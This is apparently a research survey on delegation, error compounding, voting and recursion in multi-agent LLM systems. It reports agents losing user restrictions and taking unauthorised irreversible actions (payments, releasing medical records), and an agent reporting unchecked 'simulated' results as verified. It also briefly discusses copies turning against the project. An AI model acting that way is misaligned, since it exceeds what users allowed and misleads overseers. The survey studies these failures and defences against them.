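Companies can save money by having a strong model plan the work and cheaper models carry it out. Xu and colleagues tested this arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and GPT-5.4 Nano in every other position. The figures are averages over the four kinds of hierarchy.

| Team | Runs with a lost restriction (%) | Tasks with an unauthorised action (%) |
|---|---|---|
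| Sol throughout | 46.5 | 1.0 |
| Sol lead, Nano for the rest | 50.9 | 24.9 |
| Nano throughout | 1.7 | 9.4 |

The mixed team did worse than either model working with copies of itself. Sol often left the restriction out of the assignments it wrote, but as a worker it rarely took a reserved action, even when it hadn't been told not to. Nano passed restrictions on reliably but was more likely to break them. In the mixed team, Sol gave incomplete assignments to Nano, a less cautious worker, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the danger.

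*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) attributes errors more directly to weak sub-agents. In its experiments, a lead model had a sub-agent read a store of files, some of which the researchers had tampered with. Delegation added errors when the sub-agent was weaker than the lead, but none when both were the same strong model. With untampered files, it added no errors in either case. Weak workers can't fully explain the unauthorised actions in MasDrift, though, because the all-Nano team took far fewer of them than the mixed team.

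The result for Sol is partly encouraging for HCH, which relies on workers with good sense. Here, good sense seems to have made up for almost all the missing instructions. But 99% of the reserved actions were irreversible, and most had effects outside the organisation. A careful worker might hesitate before paying a supplier or releasing a medical record, even if nobody had told it to wait. It could not guess a restriction specific to one user, such as a wish to keep a certain colleague out of the discussion.

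### Checking actions against the original request

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to enforce the restrictions. In both, a separate model first reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule sets what agents may use the tool on and whether they may use it now, only after approval, or never. Before a tool runs, software compares the call with the rule and allows it, asks the user to confirm it, or blocks it.

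One method keeps these rules outside the tree and checks every call against them. The other passes permissions down with each handoff, and a parent can tighten them to suit the subtask but never loosen them.

Passing permissions down brought unauthorised actions almost to zero, but it stopped much of the legitimate work. In the mixed team, across peer networks and hierarchies, it blocked 51.7% of the necessary tool calls, and completion fell by 36.3 points. Checking against the original request reduced that team's unauthorised actions from 12.5% to 2.0% of tasks and lowered completion by only 4.5 points, or 1.6 points across all the models.

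The difference comes from where the rules are kept. A parent call often can't predict which tools a sub-call will need, so it may forbid one that turns out to be necessary, and no call further down can restore it. If each handoff wrongly withholds a share r of the remaining necessary permissions, (1 − r)ᵏ of them are left after k handoffs. This method therefore brings back compounding loss, but of permissions instead of restrictions. With the central check, a bad handoff can still lead a worker to attempt the wrong action, but it can't change the rule that determines whether the action is allowed. This fits the theorem of Ao and colleagues, since once a handoff drops information about the user's limits that was in the original request, no later message can recover it.

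The 2.0% is also a somewhat pessimistic estimate. The experiment had no real user, so the software automatically approved every request for confirmation, and most of the remaining reserved actions followed such an approval. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had always refused, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or less for every team. Completion dropped by another 5.8 points for the all-Sol team and by at most 1.1 points for the others.

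A central check is hard to reconcile with Christiano's security amplification, which protects workers by keeping complicated inputs away from them. Whatever writes the check's rules has to read the user's whole request, so an attack hidden in the request would reach it. In strong HCH, workers could at least carry a pointer to the original request and have someone consult it before an irreversible step.

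For the Codex user, a rule based on the request would have allowed deletion only within one project directory, and a command to delete the rest of the home directory should have failed the check regardless of what the handoff said. But MasDrift contains no coding tasks, and its tools have narrow purposes, such as issuing a payment. A shell command's effects are harder to predict, especially if it runs a script the sub-agent has just written.

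## How errors build up on the way back to the root

A tree can return a wrong answer even when the user's goal reaches every sub-call intact. If the copy of Hugh who works out 300 × 19 returns 5,600 instead of 5,700, and his parent adds it to 1,500,000 without noticing, the first Hugh answers 1,761,569 instead of 1,761,669, even though everyone else did their job perfectly. Error compounding is the fall in a tree's overall reliability as mistakes like this reach the root.

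### If every call must be right

In the simplest model, a tree makes N calls, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The tree then succeeds with probability pᴺ.

In a binary tree, every call above the bottom level starts two others. With six levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 calls. If each call is right 99% of the time, the tree succeeds only 28% of the time. A seventh level would raise the number of calls to 255 and cut the success rate to 8%.

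The usual remedy is to try each call several times and take the majority answer. If ε is the chance that one try is wrong, the chance that at least two of three independent tries are wrong is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

If each try has an error rate of ε = 1% and errors are independent, a majority vote over three tries fails in about 0.03% of calls. But suppose half of all errors are shared, so that all three tries make the same mistake in 0.5% of calls. Voting then removes almost all the other errors but none of the shared ones.

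| Tries per call | Chance that a call's final answer is wrong | Chance that the tree succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 28% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 96% |
| Majority of three, half of errors shared | 0.51% | 52% |

More votes would hardly help in the last case. Even if voting removed every unshared error, the tree would succeed only 53% of the time. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the limit more general. If ρ is the correlation between votes, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of

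n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, which is roughly the correlation in this example, three votes count as 1.5 and a thousand count as just under two.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano saw in 2016 that errors would build up under repeated amplification. Each round builds a stronger reasoner out of many decisions by the previous one, so even an unlikely failure could soon become nearly certain. Reliability amplification is meant to lower the failure rate again between rounds.

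In his scheme, three copies of a worker discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Let ε be the chance that a copy has turned against the project. The chance of two or more bad copies is about 3ε², which is negligible if ε is small. The chance of exactly one is about 3ε, and a random choice among the three proposals would select the bad copy's a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about ε. The scheme therefore helps only if sound copies can recognise good proposals more often than chance.

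Using several copies to reduce errors is harder for open-ended work than for sums. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers can't agree on which to adopt, there may be no way to get the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a bad copy that is much smarter than the others could steer them to a choice whose harm they can't see. In a task with many steps, they also need a plan that all of them can continue, because otherwise choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that only that copy understands.

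Failures must also be rare on every question, not just on average. If a call is right only 40% of the time on some question, a majority vote of three calls will be right only 35% of the time. The extreme case is an input that would corrupt every copy, which Christiano leaves to security amplification.

Larger trees need more reliable workers at the start. With three independent tries per call, the 127-call tree fails with a probability of about 127 × 3ε² = 381ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/381, or about 0.26%. Suppose developers train a model exactly as reliable as this tree and build the next tree from it. Starting from 1%, the failure rate rises to about 4% after one round and 40% after two. Starting from 0.1%, it falls to 0.04% and then to 0.006%. The 96% success rate in the table, though much better than 28%, is therefore still too low for repeated amplification.

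Voting also takes time that the workers could have spent on the task. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification costs Δ in ability and divides the failure rate by R. Christiano's condition for progress is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The ability gained for each unit of reliability lost must exceed the ability lost in restoring that unit. He found this quite plausible but not certain.

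### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that voting works very well when errors are mostly independent. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

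Each call made a single move. It received the rules, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting all s moves right. With one error per thousand tries, a run without voting would almost certainly fail. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of success, and a lead of three gives 99.9%.

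GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, made every move correctly with a required lead of three. The system threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the reasoning behind such answers was often confused.

The necessary lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows as s ln s. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the cost by about 2,000. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly between samples.

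People supplied the decomposition, so the model did not have to work out how to split the puzzle. Every prompt told it to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The calls also formed a chain, each continuing from the last, rather than a tree.

A smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues came closer to HCH. GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems recursively, and other calls voted on both the proposed splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, though multiplication problems can be split in well-known ways.

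Even in the Hanoi run, errors were not fully independent. One move needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the published samples, both wrong answers came from mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Both contained the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the wrong votes were split between them.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

On other puzzles, errors fall mostly on a few steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces by sliding and jumping them. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 for thirteen pieces a side. The prompt again explained the strategy, and each call made one move.

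On most moves, the models almost never made a mistake. But with twelve or more pieces a side, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, so voting favoured the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles it solved.

| Method | 11 pieces a side | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Voting on each move | 76 | 16 | 0 |
| Voting with lookahead | 100 | 56 | 76 |

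With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of the puzzles with sixteen pieces a side but none with fifteen. It presumably failed on the shorter puzzle because the solution includes a move that it usually gets wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé use lookahead to correct errors. If the first votes on a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the plans determine the vote. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to reconsider. But if all the first votes are for the same wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

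Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a mixed group of models might do better than copies of one. HCH would not have this advantage, because its copies would all find the same steps hard.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Each call in the Hanoi run included only the current position and the previous move. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied models that continue in one conversation with all their earlier answers in context. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

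If accuracy per step stays constant at p, the chance of completing a chain like this without error, pᴺ, falls to 50% after about ln 0.5 / ln p steps. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. In practice, accuracy did not stay constant. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50% within 15 turns.

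To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning". They suggest that it arises because models learn to continue whatever pattern they see. Larger models performed better with long histories but were no less affected by errors in them.

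Self-conditioning can't lower pᴺ, because under pᴺ a run has already failed after its first mistake. It matters when a system could still recover, because it makes recovery less likely.

Fresh sub-calls might help because they can't copy mistakes that aren't in their context. Showing a model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy on the running total. Likewise, a child's abandoned attempts can't affect a parent that receives only the child's answer. But a fresh call still starts from what its parent gives it. If the running total is already ten too high, the call can add the next number correctly and still return a total ten too high.

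Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning before each answer also solved the problem. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Later work suggests that reasoning is only a partial solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models a wrong draft solution and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy dropped from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 lost at most about six percentage points on any of four such sets when given one wrong draft. In tests on open-weight models, telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

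The difference may be that these drafts contained the full working, while Sinha's models saw only earlier totals. Hu and Ramachandran likewise found that a wrong conclusion does more harm when a sub-call also sees the reasoning behind it.

GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, but more accurate when it took a majority vote over separate attempts. A parent that rejects an answer may therefore do better to start a fresh sub-call than to send the failed attempt back for revision.

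### When pᴺ is too pessimistic or too optimistic

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It concludes that real runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course.

The formula is too pessimistic when a tree can succeed despite some wrong calls. For example, when Qwen3-Coder compared how often two kinds of question occurred, a few wrong labels need not have changed the result. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured this tolerance by planting factual errors in six designs of multi-agent system. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same error in an input shared by all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The shared error did more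 damage because it reached more agents and left none unaffected to outvote or correct the others.

Parents can also repair mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a coordinator that detects each worker's error with a fixed probability d. If a parent fixes everything it detects, each call's failure rate drops from ε to ε(1 − d), and the tree succeeds with probability

(1 − ε(1 − d))ᴺ.

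If parents caught and fixed half of all errors, the 127-call tree would succeed 53% of the time instead of 28%.

The formula is too optimistic when errors always fall on the same calls. Suppose 126 of the 127 calls are always right and one is always wrong. The average reliability is 99.2%, for which the formula gives a 37% chance of success, but this tree never succeeds. The formula is too pessimistic when errors all happen in the same runs. If all 127 calls fail together 1% of the time and are otherwise right, the tree succeeds 99% of the time.

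The calls in a tree often run on the same model, so if a sub-call gets a question wrong, the copies that vote on the answer and the parent that checks it may make the same mistake. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A parent that could recognise the right answer when a model gave it would therefore do much better than a majority vote.

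### How often parents catch bad answers

The available studies measure parts of this process, but none plants wrong answers in the sub-calls of a recursive tree and counts how many the parent rejects. Zeng's planted name does not test this, because the later calls had nothing to check it against.

*MASIF* (2026) studies a fairly similar problem in multi-agent runs, classifying hidden errors by what happened to them afterwards. A manager or planner redirected the work after 9.8% of the errors, and another agent without a managing role made up for 1.4%. Of the 298 interventions by managers, 262 were in runs that failed anyway.

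Agents often have the evidence they need to catch a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence contradicted the error before the final failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

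An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the wrong belief behind it. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, which excludes every run in which a parent caught a mistake in time, so their figures don't show how often errors are caught in general.

More evidence comes from agents that check finished work, whether their own or someone else's. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models reviewing finished code did barely better than chance at telling whether it was right. But when told only that verification had failed, they repaired a third to a half of the errors they had missed. The ten agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) almost always checked their work, yet many errors survived, and the agents fixed only 49% of the errors their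 checks correctly exposed. Cognition's count of the bugs its reviewing agent catches doesn't show how many it misses.

These results suggest that a parent helps most when it has information the sub-call lacked, such as a failed test. Repeating the request is not enough if the request caused the mistake. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), retries fixed temporary tool failures but reproduced errors whose cause, such as an ambiguous instruction, remained.

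A strong parent may not make up for weak sub-calls. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that strong sub-agents under a weaker lead did better on a research benchmark than weak sub-agents under a stronger lead.

The root can also make its own mistakes, and no other call checks its final answer unless the system adds a separate reviewer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in the final reports of three research systems to the agents that made them. The lead agent made 84.7% of the errors in one system, 52.6% in another and 100% in the third. In the first two, most of the lead agent's errors were faulty citations. Even with perfect sub-calls, these systems would probably still have made more than half of their errors.

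## When more calls or deeper recursion lower accuracy

Developers can use more compute on a task by asking a model the same question several times and taking a vote, or by letting sub-calls make their own sub-calls. Extra votes lower accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong, and extra levels of recursion lower it when calls are bad at managing other calls.

### Voting on easy and hard questions

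In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer. On 500 claims to fact-check, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000.

They attribute this to the mix of easy and hard questions. A question is "easy" for a model if its most common answer is right, and "hard" if some wrong answer is more common. Voting favours the most common answer, so extra votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. GPT-3.5 judged one claim correctly 34% of the time and gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough votes it would almost always get that claim wrong.

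Suppose every question in a test has two possible answers. A model gets half the questions right 85% of the time and the other half right 35% of the time. The table shows the percentage of questions it gets right with different numbers of votes.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 35.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 28.2 | 61.05 |
| 5 | 97.3 | 23.5 | 60.4 |
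| 7 | 98.8 | 20.0 | 59.4 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The first two extra votes raise accuracy by 8.9 points on the easy questions and lower it by 6.8 on the hard ones. The next two raise it by only 3.4 points on the easy questions, because the model already gets nearly all of them right, and lower it by 4.7 on the hard ones. With seven votes, the model is less accurate than with a single call.

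Let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the model's accuracy on them and p₂ its accuracy on the hard ones. When accuracy rises and then falls like this, the best number of votes is roughly

K* = 2 log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

In the example this gives 2.9, so three votes are best. Developers can estimate the best number of votes for a real task from a small sample of questions with known answers.

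Voting can help even when a model is usually wrong, if the question has many possible answers. A model that is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers gives each wrong answer only 10% of the time, so the right answer tends to win. This may be why voting worked well for Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. They ran a recursive language model eight times on each task, kept the runs that shared the most common answer, and chose among those by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. As they describe it, the second step can change the answer only in a tie, so the method is close to a majority vote. It raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 37.1% to 59.7% on open-ended questions about 1,000 documents.

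A parent call that takes a majority vote among its sub-calls' answers usually can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones. In the two-answer example, about 65% of the votes on a hard question go to the wrong answer, and collecting more votes only makes that majority look more trustworthy.

### Recursive language models at depths 0 to 3

Zhang and colleagues tested their recursive language model at four depths. At depth 0 the model makes no sub-calls, and sub-calls can write code only at depth 2 or higher. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. BrowseComp+ has questions whose answers combine facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG is the question-labelling benchmark, and the task in OOLONG-Pairs is to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. Scores are percentages, except that OOLONG-Pairs is scored out of 100, with penalties for both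 missing and wrong pairs.

| Root model | Task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp+ | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp+ | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
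| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose with every extra level of recursion, and its average cost per task was $0.39 at depth 3, compared with $0.69 at depth 0. That test has only 20 questions, but the rise is large and steady. On CodeQA, the third level undid the gains from the first two, but the eight-point drop amounts to four of the 50 questions and could be chance.

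Qwen3-Coder's accuracy fell as recursion got deeper on CodeQA, and it fell after the first level on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to coding errors. Qwen3-Coder's runs contained many more syntax errors than GPT-5's, even when the final answer was right. At depth 2 or more, every sub-call that writes code can make the same kind of error and return a failed result to its parent.

This is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues counted syntax errors only in the runs at depth 1, so they didn't observe the errors spreading. The explanation also doesn't account for two results. Qwen3-Coder had already lost ten points on CodeQA at depth 1, where sub-calls don't write code, and it gained more than twenty points on BrowseComp+ at depth 2, where sub-calls do write code. The documents in BrowseComp+ contain 6 to 11 million tokens, so letting sub-calls search their own share of the text may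 have helped more than the extra mistakes hurt.

Roy and colleagues provide better evidence with a system that replaces model-written code with a fixed, tested program. If coding errors make recursion fail, weak models should gain the most from this change, and they did. Average accuracy rose by up to 21.9 points for weak models and 18.6 for medium ones, and the system ran 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast.

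Alizadeh and colleagues also repeated the comparison between depth 0 and depth 1, using the same models and three of the same benchmarks. The table shows how many points the sub-calls added or removed.

| Root model | Task | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp+ | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
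| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp+ | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

In four of the six rows, sub-calls helped in one study and hurt in the other. They helped both models in both studies only on OOLONG, and the gain for GPT-5 there shrank from 20 points to 2.5. Differences of a few points between depths therefore mean little. Of the three benchmarks, OOLONG also has the clearest use for sub-calls, because the answer depends on understanding almost every line. Without sub-calls, Qwen3-Coder had to guess the labels from keywords.

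Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main reason these systems work. With GPT-5, choosing among eight attempts without sub-calls beat a single recursive attempt on all three benchmarks, including CodeQA, where the scores were 74.1 and 59.5. Both methods had the same time limits, but eight attempts use more computation than one. On OOLONG, choosing among eight attempts scored higher with sub-calls (65.5) than without them (60.7).

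### A small reproduction

*Think, But Don't Overthink* tested two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It compared each model on its own, given the whole prompt, with the recursive system at depths 1 and 2. The tasks were OOLONG and finding a phrase or number hidden in a long, unrelated text.

| Task | Model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrase | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
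| Hidden phrase | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find the hidden phrase by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Depth 2 took almost four times as long as depth 1, even though it used about a fifth fewer tokens.

The logs contain three types of failure. In the first, the model stopped relying on the text. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a passage, DeepSeek at depth 2 instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, from 2 to 126. In the second, the model confused its programming environment with its reply to the user. Kimi, for example, worked out an answer and then returned the line of Python that would have printed it. In the third, the model kept checking its work. DeepSeek spent more than twelve minutes labelling, counting and comparing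 for one OOLONG question, then returned all of these steps instead of an answer in the required form.

The study is too small to establish the effect of a second level of recursion. Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 85 to 70 is a difference of three questions, and Kimi's drop from 60 to 55 is a difference of one. DeepSeek also scored zero on OOLONG even though it had found the answers, because it wrote long explanations where the scoring program required a short answer in a fixed format. At least part of its apparent 42-point gain from recursion therefore came from better formatting.

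Kimi's loss of more than 26 points at depth 1 is harder to dismiss. The OOLONG texts in this test had at most about 65,000 tokens, and Kimi already handled them well in a single context. Alizadeh and colleagues likewise found that recursion often did worse than the plain model when the input fitted in the model's context window.

### What unlimited depth adds in theory

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* seems to conflict with these results, since it proves that depth can greatly expand the range of problems a model can solve. The paper considers a model that can read at most S tokens at a time, where S is at least the length of the problem. Ignoring constant factors, a model that reasons in one growing text can solve every problem that takes S steps, and none that needs much more than S² steps. If it can call itself to a fixed depth, it can solve every problem that needs S units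 of memory, however many steps that takes. With unlimited depth, it can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in S.

Recursion to a fixed depth is better than a plain chain of reasoning but only matches periodic summarising. The paper also proves that no other way of managing a single context can beat periodic summarising.

These theorems are compatible with Qwen3-Coder getting worse at depth 2. They guarantee that some model could carry out the recursion correctly, but the experiments use models that make mistakes and mostly weren't trained in recursion. The number of levels in the proof can be exponential in the working memory, and without a way to store and reuse answers, the calls may repeat a lot of work. Even if only one call in a million failed, a binary tree with twenty levels below the root, which has about 2.1 million calls, would finish without a failure only 12%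 of the time.

The benchmarks also don't require deep recursion. Labelling a few thousand questions is long but simple work that one level of sub-calls can divide up. Searching for a hidden phrase needs even less decomposition. According to the paper, recursion doesn't solve the problem of finding the right passage in a long input, so the theory gives no reason to expect DeepSeek to improve on that task.

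Deeper recursion looks more useful when researchers train a model for it. In one of the paper's experiments, a three-billion-parameter model learned to solve logic puzzles by deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. It sets one value, calls itself on what remains, and tries the opposite value if that fails. After training on easy and medium puzzles, it solved 98% of new easy puzzles, 95% of new medium ones, and 64% of hard ones. Among several much larger models given only ordinary instructions, the best solved 52.9% of the hard puzzles, hardly better than guessing.

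In the other experiment, researchers trained three small models from scratch on Go with a 4 × 4 board, then tested them on positions that needed longer searches than any in training. The recursive model reproduced the entire search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model that could erase and summarise its work and 1.0% for one that reasoned in a single growing text. This comparison is fairer than the one with logic puzzles because all three models were the same size and trained on the same searches.

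In both experiments, the training examples supplied the recursive method, so the models only had to learn to follow it. Zhang and colleagues got a more general improvement by training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder. The trained model did much better as a recursive language model on unrelated tasks and was more than three times as fast, which they attribute to better decisions and fewer mistakes. Some of the harm from recursion therefore seems to come from a lack of training in how to use it.

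### Which tasks gain from several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, a lead agent assigned the work. In the second, the agents discussed it as equals, and the third combined both methods. In the fourth and simplest, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. Teams and single agents had the same limit on total turns.

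Using a team changed scores by an average of −0.3% in relative terms, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, teams with a lead agent raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read news and regulations while another searched company filings and a third studied the company's operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent in relative terms. To craft a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, which left less of the budget for crafting.

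The difference fits the distinction between independent and dependent subtasks. Several agents can gather financial evidence at once, but each crafting step depends on the one before. Effects were smaller on tasks in between, where teams gained at most 9.2% on web research and lost between 2% and 15% on software engineering.

The researchers estimated from all 260 combinations of model, task and design that extra agents start to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The estimate is rough because their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. Exceptions occurred on both sides of this threshold. Single agents succeeded on only 34.4% of a set of command-line tasks, yet teams with a lead agent did 19% worse. On office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, teams of equals did slightly better.

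The study also measured the extra work that coordination failures created. Teams whose agents worked separately had 17.2 times as much of it as a single agent, and teams with a lead agent had 4.4 times as much. The teams' rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, so most of the extra work was wasted effort rather than wrong answers.

### Equal amounts of reasoning

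Limiting turns doesn't fully equalise compute, because agents can write more or less in a turn. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) instead gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. They used questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

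| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Agents solve steps in order | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Agents solve subtasks in parallel | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Agents take different roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Agents debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Agents answer separately, judge chooses | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, the single agent did worse than most teams. From 500 tokens upwards, it was the best design or statistically tied with the best. At 10,000 tokens, teams in which each agent saw the whole question were almost as accurate as the single agent, but the two designs that split the question into parts were still less accurate. Since every team had to divide its budget among several agents, this is evidence against splitting such questions at all.

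The token limits were not exact for Google's Gemini models. With a nominal limit of 1,000 tokens on one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about twice as much reasoning in a team of agents that worked in steps as it did alone. The single agent still gave more right answers, even though the extra reasoning should have favoured the team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates. This sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent had missed, but more often it lost track of the question.

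Tran and Kiela's explanation resembles Ao and colleagues' theorem about delegation. Agents that receive only messages can't have more information about the answer than a single agent that receives everything, but the single agent loses its advantage if it can't make good use of what it receives. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent still did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the team that worked in steps did better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but did not remove it.

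These questions all fit easily in one context, so the experiment can't show what happens when the input is too long for a single call. GPT-5 by itself scored zero on Zhang and colleagues' BrowseComp+ tasks because the documents did not fit. Letting it search the documents with code, without any sub-calls, raised its score to 88.0. Adding one level of sub-calls raised it by only another 3.3 points.

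## Summarizing whole books in layers

A model may need only a few passages to answer a question about a long document, but a summary depends on the whole text. Early language models couldn't read a novel all at once, so researchers had them summarize it in layers. The results show what is lost as a tree of calls passes summaries up to the root.

### Hierarchical merging and incremental updating

In hierarchical merging, separate model calls summarise short chunks of the book. Other calls merge neighbouring summaries into shorter ones, and the merging repeats until only one summary is left. In incremental updating, a model reads the chunks in order and keeps a running summary. It adds what seems important from each chunk and compresses the summary whenever it gets too long.

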